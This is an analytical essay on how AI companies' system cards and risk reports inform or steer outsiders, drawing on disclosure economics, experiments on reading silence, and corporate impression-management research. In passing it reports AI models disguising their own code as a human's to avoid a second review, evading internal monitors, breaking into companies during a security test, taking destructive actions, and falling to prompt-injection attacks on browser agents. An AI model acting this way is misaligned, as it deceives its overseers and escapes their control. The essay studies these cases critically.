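# When AI companies' own risk documents inform outsiders and when they steer them

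## What the documents are, and what it means to inform or to steer

Companies that build advanced AI models also write most of what the public can read about how those models might do harm. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a document that describes the dangers it looked for, the results of its safety tests, and its reasons for thinking the release acceptable. Reporters base their first stories on this document, researchers plan experiments around it, and regulators and corporate buyers consult it, often because nobody else has yet had enough access to the model to write anything comparable.

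The company that writes a risk document also sells the product. The document can still be accurate, and companies do publish findings that make them look bad. But the company chooses which dangers to cover, so even an accurate document can leave readers focused mainly on the dangers the company would prefer them to consider.

### Three kinds of document

A system card is a developer's report on one model or product at release. It describes what the model or product can do, how it did on safety tests, its known faults and the safeguards around it. Some companies call it a model card or a model report, and no one enforces a distinction between the terms. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses one of these names on its title page and another in its second paragraph.

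Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, illustrates the range of topics in these documents. It covers help with biological weapons, hacking, child safety, whether the model misleads its users, and the model's own welfare. Plenty of it is unflattering. In one of its five examples of how the model falls short of human researchers, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

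Companies normally publish these documents when they release a model, but not always. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, eleven months after promising at a summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google later published a short card, and a spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family".

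A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which capabilities the developer would count as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if they appear. Examples include Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies publish new versions when they see fit. Google DeepMind lists four between May 2024 and April 2026. The people who read frameworks closely tend to be policy researchers and officials who want to know what a company has committed to. Everyone else encounters the framework through the system card, because the framework largely determines what the card covers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the chapter on the Preparedness Framework runs from page 32 to page 79, while the chapter on bias takes up less than a page.

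Risk reports are rarer. They are periodic arguments about how much danger a company's models pose, and their publication isn't tied to a model release. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another, with redactions, in August. Its system cards now partly update these reports. The Fable 5 card has sections on how the model changes the earlier analysis of biological weapons and of automated AI research. In the card for its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic refers to the August report to explain its "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents.

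Most readers of risk reports are specialists. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic shared existing internal materials with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and answered METR's questions about a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

No single document serves all these people well. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who have both worked on sustainability reporting for decades, point out that benchmark scores may help a researcher or customer but mean little to an investor or policymaker. An investor would rather know where a company's risks are concentrated and who on the board is responsible for them.

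### From two pages to three hundred

The name "model card" comes from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, which described a much shorter document than today's model cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a one- or two-page record of what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people, broken down by traits such as age, sex and skin type. The worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. The breakdown mattered because a good average score can hide a bad score for one group. The record was partly for people deciding whether to use the model for a particular job.

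Later cards kept the format's name but served a different purpose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, covered a general-purpose product with filters and usage rules around it, and addressed questions such as whether the product could help somebody make a weapon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still describes model cards as "simple, structured overviews", which fits Google's cards better than its rivals'.

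The documents have grown, but unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) put Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 122 pages. The Fable 5 card, a year later, ends on page 317. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, in the version of 9 July 2026, ends on page 80. Gemini 3 Pro has two documents from Google DeepMind, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), with 26 pages including the cover, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), with eight numbered pages.

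So ranking the documents by their page counts of 317, 80 and 26 compares unlike things. Google puts its detailed safety results in one document and a summary in another, while Anthropic puts nearly everything in one, including 56 pages of capability benchmarks and 34 on the model's welfare. Without those pages and the appendix, Anthropic's document would still be the longest, at more than 200 pages. Google also saves space by referring readers to other documents, as when the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* sends them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more on the model's known limitations.

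Companies also revise these documents after publication, so their lengths can change. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, lists the Fable card at 319 pages, but the corrected version has 317. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with a dated change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI announced in the log a fuller account of its alignment tests' limits, including that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

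A document's length is a poor guide to how much readers learn from it. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reads system cards regularly but admits skipping parts of this one. Less patient readers will stop at the summary, and for sixteen days the summary of the Fable 5 card gave the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anyone who read only the summary before Anthropic corrected it on 25 June got the wrong rating. The error made the company look slightly worse, so there is no reason to suspect a motive.

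### Telling informing from steering

A document informs outsiders if it makes their beliefs more accurate or lets them check something they could not check before. It steers them if it shifts their attention or conclusions towards what suits its author. A document can steer outsiders even if it contains no false statements and its author does not intend to mislead them.

Each definition suggests a test. To find out whether a card made readers' beliefs more accurate, researchers can ask them a question with a knowable answer before and after they read it, such as how often in a hundred tasks a model deletes files it should have left alone. If the true figure is five and the typical guess moves from twenty to eight, the card informed them. If the guess drops to zero, the card left them too confident, even if everything it said was true.

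The other test concerns scrutiny, meaning what outsiders examine. It compares the experiments they run, the questions they ask the company and the stories they write after the document appears with what they would have done without it. Scrutiny is harder to study than belief because nobody directly observes what outsiders would have done without the document.

The two tests can give different results for the same document. Imagine that a company, Calder, releases an office assistant. Ten outside teams plan to examine it, five to see whether it helps with biological weapons and five to see whether it damages users' files. Calder publishes a card with forty pages on biology, including everything needed to repeat the experiments. In one sentence near the end, Calder mentions that the assistant may occasionally take actions the user did not request. The whole card is accurate. Because it makes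 the biology work easier to start, nine of the ten teams now work on biology, and their beliefs about it become more accurate. Only one team still looks for file damage, and it is too small to discover that the assistant wipes a customer's shared backup about once in every two hundred jobs.

Suppose a competitor, Northgate, wants to win Calder's customers. For that reason alone, it publishes a card boasting that its own assistant almost never deletes anything, and releases the deletion test with the full logs. The test works on any assistant, so outsiders run it on Calder's, Northgate's and half a dozen others. Someone reading the logs notices that the test doesn't cover shared folders and writes a better one. Northgate's advertisement has led outsiders to scrutinize more assistants, including Northgate's.

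Steering does not always do harm. Outside attention is scarce, so if biology really was the larger danger, sending nine teams there may have been sensible. A reasonable baseline for judging harm is what a well-informed outsider with no stake in the company would have chosen to examine. People will disagree about that choice, sometimes badly, but it is a better standard than the company's motives, which outsiders can rarely establish.

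Real documents tend to both inform and steer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of GPT-6 Astra gave readers seven "most important things to know", which OpenAI chose itself. One of them is that the model sometimes managed to evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. This is bad news for the company, and outsiders could hardly have found it out for themselves.

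Media researchers use three terms for ways a source can influence what others look at. Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects people think matter, rather than what they conclude about them. In its classic test, published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important with the issues their news sources had covered. Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out. For example, "an attacker tricked the model" and "the company's filter failed" can describe the same event. An information subsidy, communication scholar Oscar Gandy's term, is ready-made material that a source gives journalists, which makes its version of events easier to report. A system card provides a lot of this material, including charts and a summary.

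### How far the comparison with company accounts goes

The largest body of evidence on documents like these comes from corporate reporting. Economists and accounting researchers have studied annual reports, earnings announcements and environmental disclosures for decades. They ask when managers volunteer bad news, how investors interpret silence, and how managers use wording and layout to flatter the company ("impression management"). The basic situation is the same in AI, where an informed author has a stake in how readers react and the readers cannot see inside the company.

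Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI models rarely shows outsiders the precise conditions of an evaluation or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Charnock and colleagues examine the models that developers use internally to write code, generate training data and run research, some of which outsiders cannot test at all. They list as one drawback of disclosure for a developer that admitting to highly autonomous models, or to thin human oversight, could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. A developer with that worry has a reason to care what its readers examine next.

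The comparison is loose in other places too, most obviously on audits. A listed company that exaggerates its profits in a press release must before long publish audited accounts, which researchers can compare with the release. A statement that alignment risk is very low faces no such check. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice now call for some reporting on AI risk, but a duty to report is not an audit. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers let outsiders see private information, they typically do so under one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of what the outsiders write.

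Much of the accounting research also relies on share prices. If the price falls on the day of a disclosure, investors probably learned something they did not like, and a researcher can measure the drop. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when they published their early cards, so they had no public share price. Google's parent, Alphabet, has one, but it reflects search advertising and much else besides Gemini.

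The hardest difference to overcome is that there is no agreed way to measure the risk. Between November 2025 and July 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its "critical capability levels", Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities in chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" in cybersecurity. These ratings have no common scale. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to adopt the long-standing reporting principles of comparability and consistency. That would help, but at present both OpenAI and Google warn readers against comparing certain safety results even with those in their own earlier cards.

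Companies also change their thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model, reached Google's early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google then revised its framework. The later Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but it did not reach the revised threshold, which Google DeepMind calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google may be right, but outsiders have no underlying records to check the new threshold against, as an accountant who doubted a restated profit would have invoices.

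## Why companies disclose bad news, and how readers misread silence

AI companies published unflattering facts about their models before any law required them to. Conscience and the wish to look responsible may explain some of this. Economists have an explanation that doesn't depend on conscience. If readers assume the worst about a company that keeps quiet, publishing a mediocre result does less damage than hiding it. This argument depends on several conditions, and AI companies meet few of them.

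### Why silence should mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a seller would reveal about goods that buyers cannot inspect before paying. In one example, a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples and knows how many are inside. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not label it falsely.

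Suppose that every number is equally likely, and that buyers pay for the number of apples they expect to find. If no seller labelled anything, buyers would expect 50 apples in every box, so every seller with more than 50 would gain by adding a label. Once they do, the unlabelled boxes hold at most 50 apples, and buyers expect 25. Now the sellers with 26 to 50 apples do better with a label. Buyers lower their guess to 12 or 13, more sellers label their boxes, and this continues until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this unravelling.

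A quicker proof starts with P, the number of apples that buyers expect in an unlabelled box. Every seller with more than P apples adds a label, so the unlabelled boxes hold between 0 and P apples, and on average half of P. Buyers are right only if P equals half of P, which means that P is zero. Smith gives the general version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The average of the values below P is always less than P, so the argument doesn't depend on every number being equally likely.

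Vague labels do not help the seller either. If a seller promises "at least six apples" on the label, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist, which has no rival to expose it. The same year, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* about a salesman who can conceal facts but cannot misstate them.

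For an AI company, the equivalent of the apple count might be how often its model passes a safety test. A company whose model passes 60 times in a hundred would publish the score, so that nobody mistakes it for a company whose model passes 10 times. The result needs all of the following:

- Sellers cannot lie, because somebody can check what they disclose.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
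- Buyers can take in everything the seller discloses.
- All buyers want the same thing, such as more apples.
- Buyers draw the harsh conclusion from silence, and sellers expect them to.
- The seller cares only about what buyers think of the goods now.

Milgrom relaxed one of these conditions in the original paper. If the salesman has many facts and the buyer can take in only a few, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer therefore assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. Someone who spends half an hour on a long system card is in the buyer's position, and would need to be just as suspicious of whatever the company left out of the summary.

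### When silence has an innocent explanation

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure. Suppose a company's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishing it costs 10 points. Good companies still publish and bad ones now stay silent. The dividing line, T, is the quality at which a company does equally well either way. If it publishes, it gets T minus the cost, c. If it stays silent, it gets whatever readers expect of a silent company, which is the average quality below T. So T solves

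T − c = E[x | x below T],

where the right-hand side means the average of x among companies with x below T. When all qualities are equally likely, that average is half of T, so T is twice the cost. A cost of 10 gives a dividing line of 20. Readers credit silent companies with 10, and a company with a quality of 15 accepts this, because publishing would leave it with only 5.

A fifth of companies now say nothing, and if the cost reaches 50, all of them stay silent. Smith says the cost comes from producing or verifying the information and from giving competitors something useful. He also notes a common criticism, that the cost in the model is the same whatever the company has to report. In AI the cost probably varies, because a full account of how testers got an AI model to help with a pathogen could help somebody else do the same. The most serious findings may therefore also be the costliest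 to publish.

Another innocent explanation for silence is that the company has nothing to disclose. In a model by Ronald Dye (1985), which Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed in 1988, a company may have no information and cannot prove that it has none. Companies with bad news can then stay silent, because readers can't distinguish them from companies with no news.

Take a thousand companies, and suppose that half have no information about their own quality. These 500 are silent because they have to be, and their average quality is 50. Of the other 500, those below the dividing line T choose silence. There are five of them for every point of T, and their average quality is half of T. The dividing line falls where a company gains nothing by switching, so T must equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

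T = (500 × 50 + 5T × T/2) / (500 + 5T).

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41. Roughly 207 companies are therefore hiding something, and readers rate each of them at 41 although their average quality is about 21. Readers also rate the 500 companies that have no information at 41, but would rate them at 50 if they could prove they had none. Even a small doubt about whether a company has information lets many companies hide bad news. If only one company in ten has no information, T is still about 24, so informed companies with quality below that level stay silent.

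In both models, readers correctly estimate the average quality of the companies that stay silent, but they cannot tell which of them are bad.

Safety testing fits the second model well, because outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The firm found a published safety result matched to the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, although the developers may have tested them privately. When silence is this common, readers can infer almost nothing from it about any one model, and those who assumed the worst about all 813 would surely be wrong about many.

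### What readers conclude from silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, under conditions that should have favoured it. Disclosure was free, senders could not lie, and receivers knew that senders had the information. The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds, for a total of 7,290 pairings.

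In each round, a computer paired the players and showed one of them, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, while senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. If unravelling worked, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

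The researchers ran three versions. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and never learned the results. In the second, they also never learned the results but could change roles between rounds. In the third, they could change roles and saw the true number, the guess and their own pay-off after each round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
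|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average true number after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average true number after silence, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
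| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Unravelling was about half complete. Senders nearly always reported a 4 or a 5, and usually a 3, but they hid a 2 more often than not. Receivers understood that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad. Without feedback, their guesses of the hidden number were about half a point too high on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the fixed-role version, players who had been senders estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27, close to the actual average of 2.24. A sender with a 2 therefore had little reason to report it. Playing both roles did not improve receivers' guesses much, because people who had hidden their own low numbers still overestimated the low numbers that others hid.

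Higher stakes did not help either. In an extra task at ten times the usual pay, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings. The researchers also showed players how often senders had reported and withheld each number over the first 45 rounds, but guesses did not improve. They had recommended this kind of remedy in a VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the work, because it had seemed to work. The later result makes it doubtful that publishing statistics on who discloses will be enough.

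Someone who reads system cards professionally is probably more suspicious than a student guessing numbers. But the students had an easier task, because they knew the range of possible numbers, how likely each one was, and that the sender had seen the actual number. Jin and colleagues also cite evidence from moviegoers, who had money at stake. Film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, and box-office data suggest that audiences don't fully allow for this.

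### Why AI gives readers little practice

Only the players who learned the truth after every round came to read silence correctly, and it took them more than thirty rounds. Their guesses were too high by 0.30 in the first fifteen rounds, 0.29 in the next fifteen and 0.03 in the last fifteen.

Readers of AI risk documents get nothing like this. Suppose a company leaves a test for some dangerous behaviour out of its document, and a buyer assumes there was nothing to report. If the behaviour is rare, the buyer may use the model for a year without seeing it, and will grow more confident in a mistaken belief. If the danger is a catastrophe with a one per cent chance of happening in any year, there is a 99 per cent chance that the year will end with no sign of it.

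When something goes wrong, outsiders may learn of it late. During a cybersecurity test in May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Google confirmed this in September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). Anyone who chose between AI models that summer did so without this information. By the time such news arrives, the company may also have replaced the model, and readers can easily assume the lesson applies only to old products.

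Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure may work for goods that reveal their quality quickly and repeatedly, such as crunchy cereal. They expect it to fall short for the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, where complete disclosure may require a mandatory rule. The dangers of an AI model are much harder to observe than the cleanliness of a kitchen.

### Why a company might confess, or decide not to look

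A company that cared only about what readers think of it today, as assumed so far, would never volunteer news worse than what readers expected from silence. Yet managers often do. Smith cites Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma (2020), who found that the standard models cannot account for how many bad-news forecasts companies make.

One reason companies disclose bad news is that they fear being taken to court for hiding it. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) cites the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed to pay $3 billion after withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. In the paper's model, bad news may reach the public at any time from another source, and a company that hid it then pays a penalty. The expected cost of hiding bad news is the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty. If outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing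 a hidden fault in a given year, and the penalty is $50 million, hiding it costs an average of $5 million a year.

In the model, if readers think that fear of the courts forces companies to disclose bad news, they start to treat silence as reassuring. Companies with bad news can exploit this by staying silent, so in equilibrium they disclose it only some of the time. Companies with good news can also stay silent and save the cost of proving it. Stricter liability could therefore lead a careful AI developer to publish less evidence that its model is safe. The threat of liability also depends on someone outside the company being able to find the fault. If only the developer can run the test, the chance of exposure may be close to zero.

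A company may also disclose bad news to build a reputation for candour, as Anne Beyer and Dye modelled in 2012. When Anthropic reports that its model tried to pass off code it had written as a human's, readers may be more inclined to believe the company when it reports that another test went well. This trust is as useful to a company that admits small faults so that readers will believe it about large ones as it is to an honest company.

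Reputation can also discourage disclosure. Jin and colleagues describe an argument by Michael Grubb (2011) that a company may keep even good news to itself, because publishing this year makes silence harder to explain next year. A developer that published a good deletion rate for its last model will face questions if the figure disappears from the next card, while one that has never published the rate can leave it out again without comment.

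The most troubling option is to skip the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out in 1985 that a seller may avoid learning about its product so that nobody can later demand the results. On the quality scale from 0 to 100, a company that readers know has tested must publish its score, for the reasons Grossman gave. That score could fall anywhere on the scale, with an average of 50. If readers know the company has not tested, they will rate it 50 for certain. The company therefore does better not to test if the test costs anything or if it dislikes risk.

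Calder, the imaginary maker of an office assistant, could follow this reasoning and never count how often its assistant wipes a shared backup. Its card would then be complete and truthful even though the assistant still had the fault.

### Danger as an advertisement

Some bad news about an AI model is also good news about what it can do. A model that can find security holes for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who might pay for that. A model that could help someone design a toxin probably knows enough chemistry to interest a drug company. So when a developer announces that its new model is dangerously capable, customers and investors may focus mostly on the capability.

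Buyers may also find the announcement more convincing than ordinary marketing. They discount boasts because any company can boast, but an admission of danger looks like a statement against the company's own interest, which makes it better evidence that the model is powerful.

Admitting that a product is dangerous can also hurt the company. Journalists, who tend to favour negative announcements, may focus on the danger, and governments may restrict the product. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about safety and national security. Officials may well have had grounds for concern beyond Anthropic's own rating of Mythos 5 on chemical and biological weapons, so candour didn't necessarily cause the delay. But the case shows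 that a reputation for danger can delay a release as well as bring free publicity.

A company's admission of risk is more credible when it invites regulation, since a company with a weak model would gain little from the scrutiny. But the company still comes out ahead if the admission brings in customers and investment that outweigh the burden of extra regulation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

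Reporting a model's hacking skill can advertise it in a way that reporting its tendency to delete files or mislead users does not. If advertising were the main motive for disclosure, system cards would cover dangerous skills at length and plain unreliability only briefly. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 fits that pattern, with its long chapter on the Preparedness Framework and very short one on bias, but it also fits a sincere belief that catastrophic misuse matters most. Advertising cannot be the whole explanation, because the cards also include faults with no sales value, such as the episode of the disguised code.

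Standard disclosure theory fits risk documents poorly because it usually assumes a single reader. Verrecchia (2001) notes in *Essays on Disclosure* that work on managers' discretion over disclosure typically treats the market as one representative consumer of information. A risk document's readers include customers, investors, regulators and competitors, and a fact that pleases some of them can alarm others.

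A few models do allow for good news that can hurt the company. Smith describes one by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton (1990), in which good news pleases investors but may attract a new competitor. The company discloses if the competitor will probably enter the market anyway, but may keep quiet if the competitor is hesitating. Alfred Wagenhofer's model of the same year is closer to the AI case because it covers any outside party that can harm the company and is more likely to do so as the news gets better. Wagenhofer found equilibria in which the company discloses only moderate values. In such an equilibrium, if the outside party is a regulator and the good news is an AI model's power, companies would disclose moderate power and keep quiet about very low or very high power.

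Philip Bond and Yao Zeng reach a similar result with a different argument, which they summarise in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Their company dislikes risk and doesn't know what its reader wants. To see why it might stay silent, suppose that an AI model's power runs from 0 to 100. An investor gives the company points equal to the model's power, while a regulator gives it 100 minus that number. The company cannot tell whose reaction will decide its future.

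A company that reveals a power of 50 gets 50 points either way, while one that reveals 95 gets either 95 or 5. If a company says nothing, suppose readers conclude that its model is either very weak or very powerful. The investor and the regulator then both settle on 50 and take off 10 because they dislike not knowing, so silence guarantees 40 points. A cautious company with a power of 95 might well prefer a guaranteed 40 to an even chance of 95 or 5. If companies rank gambles by the average logarithm of the points, a common way to model caution, those below 20 and above 80 stay silent and those in between disclose.

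Bond and Zeng cite a study in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and middling ones the most likely. That fits these models, although the top schools may not need the publicity. The models apply less closely to AI, because a system card reaches every audience at once. A developer knows that regulators will read it, and is unsure only about whose reaction will matter most. Still, the models give a reason not to assume that a company that admits to moderate dangers would also admit to extreme ones.

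### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google released a "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a six-page card followed three weeks later, and that what appeared to be the longer report came in late June. If unravelling worked, readers would have assumed during those first three weeks that the model's safety results were terrible.

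Google could say that the product was only a preview and that the paperwork was on its way, and this may have been true. In the basic models of disclosure, a company either discloses or stays silent. A promise to disclose later is a third option, and it removes most of the suspicion that silence would otherwise raise while people start using the product. Fortune reported in April that Google was making the AI model widely available to American college students.

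In August, after the card had arrived, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that the card had no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Readers had therefore gone five months without a basic fact about who had examined the model. Unlike Grossman's apple buyers, who could open the box after paying, they could not check for themselves.

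Comparison with other companies would not have helped much. Around the same time, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. With three large developers publishing little or nothing, none of them stood out. Fuller cards would still have been hard to rank. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers often test different things, and may run even the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. Unravelling requires readers to agree on which results are worse, so that the better companies can stand out.

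Some of this has since improved. The lawmakers had asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has separate sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and gives government bodies power to verify the companies' claims.

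Gaps still appear even with a law in place. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this may have broken the California law. Outsiders can't tell from a missing assessment whether the company hasn't finished it, disliked the result or never did it.

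## How wording, order and emphasis shape what readers take away

A company that publishes its test results still has to decide which to present first, what to compare them with, and whether to call a rise in failures slight or sharp. Two companies could report identical results and leave readers with different opinions of their products. Accounting researchers disagree about why managers make such choices in annual reports.

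### Two readings of company prose

Merkl-Davies and Brennan (2007), in *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives*, reviewed research on the text that managers write to accompany audited accounts. They found two schools of thought. One holds that managers use the text to share some of what they know about the business and investors don't. In this view, managers gain nothing from spin, because investors recognise it and value the company lower. The other school holds that investors can't recognise spin quickly enough, so managers can use it to raise the share price for a while, and often their own pay too.

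Most studies assumed one view or the other, with American researchers usually taking the kinder one and researchers elsewhere the harsher one. Merkl-Davies and Brennan counted only eight studies, all American, that had effectively distinguished between the two.

The schools also look for different evidence. Researchers who suspect impression management check whether the prose gets more flattering when current results are bad. Those who expect useful information check whether the prose helps predict later results and how investors respond to it. A cheerful letter in a terrible year looks like spin, but if profits recover the year after, the managers may have known something worth telling. Some researchers think everyone knows executives exaggerate and that the practice is a harmless ritual.

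### Seven ways to flatter

Brennan and Merkl-Davies's *Accounting Narratives and Impression Management* lists seven choices managers can make to improve an impression. It illustrates how persuasive such writing can be with the letter to shareholders in Enron's 2000 annual report, the last before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic's documents on Claude Fable 5 and its later models contain rough counterparts. A passage can fit one of these patterns even if nobody meant to mislead.

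Managers can make bad news hard to follow. Merkl-Davies and Brennan cite a finding by Deloitte Consulting that Enron's communications grew vaguer as its finances worsened. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains about confusing wording in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked a suspicion of being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema argues that the card doesn't make clear how common the suspicion is overall, and barely estimates how it changes the model's behaviour. Readers need to know both to judge how far to trust the other safety tests.

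Managers can also choose persuasive words. Enron's managers said the company had "metamorphosed" from a pipeline company into one whose biggest assets included "its innovative people". In the summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic calls the model's written reasoning "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. About a hundred pages later, Anthropic shows the model's reasoning on a card puzzle breaking down into arrows, skull emojis and a long "AARGH". Anthropic calls this an extreme case and says almost illegible passages are rare.

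A third choice is tone, the balance of good news and bad. Enron called its year "a success by any measure". Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of the card's alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions, and published its favourable verdict. Anthropic also did something few companies do, warning readers that the verdict was slightly more favourable than the model's own list of concerns seemed to merit.

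The order of facts also affects what readers take away. In Enron's opening paragraph, a 59 per cent rise in energy deliveries comes well before the profit figure. In the safeguards paragraph of the Fable 5 card's summary, Anthropic first says that the model performs much like its predecessors, then that it rarely refuses innocent requests, and only afterwards mentions "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

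A company can choose a flattering comparison or reject all comparisons. Enron told shareholders that its performance could not be compared with that of ordinary energy companies. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic described the model's misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Opus 4.8 is a natural comparison because Fable 5 passes risky requests to it. But in the model's card, Anthropic adds that Fable 5 does slightly worse than Mythos Preview and takes reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8.

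The choice of which figure to report can also shape what readers take away. Enron boasted in its letter of a "record" net income of $1.3 billion. Brennan and Merkl-Davies traced this to an unaudited figure that left out "items impacting comparability". The $1.3 billion did not appear in the audited income statement.

The nearest equivalent in the Fable 5 card concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In the summary, Anthropic reports the best result yet on an outside company's benchmark for these attacks. It does not mention the results for agents that use a web browser, which are on page 97:

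| With the safeguards then in use | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.5% | 25 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.0% | 8 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (with thinking) | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |

Attackers had ten attempts at each scenario. Anthropic had already built stronger safeguards that stopped every attack on Mythos 5, and planned to deploy them.

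The last of the seven choices is what to credit or blame. Enron credited its people, its global presence and its "massive market knowledge". In its review of the alignment chapter, Mythos Preview noted that Anthropic had expected some of the regressions as side effects of improving the model in other ways and had not explained those decisions. An explanation would have been useful, because a fault that comes with a wanted improvement is probably harder to remove than an accidental one.

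### What studies of wording can prove about intent

Examples from a famous fraud prove little about companies in general, so accounting researchers have used computers to measure the wording of thousands of reports.

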